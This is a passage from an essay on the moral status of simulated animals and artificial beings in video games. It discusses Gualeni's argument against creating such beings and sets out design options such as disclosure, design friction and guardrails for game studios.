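He wanted professional bodies to revise their codes urgently in light of the answers. The last question is unusual because it treats a guardrail as something that itself needs justifying. A studio that makes its dogs invulnerable decides for all players, including those who would have learned something from remorse, that nobody may kick the dogs.

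In one of two replies the journal printed, Thimbleby (2008) wrote that robots are machines, that discussion of robot ethics tends to mix science fiction with reality, and that the discussion needs a rigorous framework. The demand for a framework is fair. The answer to Whitby's second question, for instance, depends on whether we blame the abuser for harming the robot, for upsetting onlookers or for showing a vicious character.

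*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (Riek and Howard, 2014) later addressed some of the dangers to people. It discusses patients' privacy, the physical contact involved in lifting them, and the high probability that isolated patients will form emotional bonds with robots. A similar code for game studios could require them to tell players what a simulated animal is. But nobody needs a licence to design games, so such a code would mostly bind studios that already wanted to follow it.

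### Whether to create creatures that matter

Schwitzgebel and Garza's companion proposal, the design policy of the excluded middle, is to avoid creating systems whose moral status is disputable. A designer who followed it could avoid both the misleading display and the abuse. The policy would permit the scripted dog but not the advanced Norn.

In *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments* (2020), Stefano Gualeni, of the University of Malta's Institute of Games, asks whether beings that clearly matter morally belong in games. He writes about artificial beings with general intelligence but draws on arguments about animals. His criterion for moral consideration is that a being somehow expresses an interest in continuing to exist. He doesn't require sentience, because he wants the criterion to cover minds unlike ours.

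He compares the designer to a parent who knows that her child will have a poor life. The designer has less excuse, because she controls both the child and the world it will live in. He also adapts the problem of evil, the old question of how a good God could create a world full of suffering. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any virtual world built for human purposes will seriously damage and frustrate the beings in it that matter morally.
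2. It is wrong to build a world that may do this if you know how to build one that does less of it.
3. Designers can do less of it, for example by leaving such beings out.
4. So it is wrong to put such beings in worlds that would damage and frustrate them.

Damage here includes stunting a creature's abilities as well as injuring it. Gualeni's milder example is a game like tennis in which the designer, for other people's amusement, keeps the artificial players from ever becoming too good for their human opponents.

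The first premise is too strong. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an *Animal Crossing 8* whose characters really are happy when players feed and pet them, and it is hard to say how this damages them. Gualeni considers beings programmed to enjoy their limits, and compares this to a lobotomy. The comparison has some force for a mind that might otherwise have had wide ambitions, but little for a faithful copy of a fly, which lacks nothing a real fly has and might live more safely in a garden without spiders.

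Gualeni allows that putting artificial beings in a virtual world might be acceptable if they could learn what it involves, choose whether to enter and leave when they liked. No insect or dog could weigh up such an offer, so his solution does not extend to most simulated animals. A designer could instead give the creature a place the player cannot reach, where it can go whenever it wants. That would not amount to consent, but it would let the creature end an encounter that was going badly.

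### What a designer can do now

These proposals leave a studio four main options for a creature it has decided to make. The best choice depends on what the creature is.

| Option | Scripted dog | Learning creature of disputed status | Emulated insect shown as a dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or soften the display of suffering | Yes, if users still think it suffers after they stop playing | Remove sounds added for effect, but keep behaviour that comes from its learning | No, since users already see too little |
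| Add design friction | Only for indirect reasons | A reasonable precaution | Too weak if the insect can feel |
| Add a guardrail | Only for indirect reasons | Reasonable for prolonged or extreme harm | The first thing to do |
| Tell the user what it is | Often enough for adults | Yes, including what experts disagree about | Yes, but words may not make people care |

For the dog, a good first step is to tell the user how its reactions are produced, which takes little effort and misleads nobody. A line in the manual could explain that the whimper is a recording. For the learning creature, the designer could say which reactions come from learning and that experts disagree about whether it feels anything. This conveys the uncertainty better than a half-expressive face would.

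Some of the options conflict, because softening the dog's whimper removes design friction and may lead to more kicks. Making the dog run out of reach would replace that friction without suggesting that the dog is in pain.

Giving the insect, which appears as a dot, legs and an injured limp would help most users care about it, but a few would enjoy hurting it more. The designer should therefore stop the click from killing or injuring the insect before she makes it look alive.
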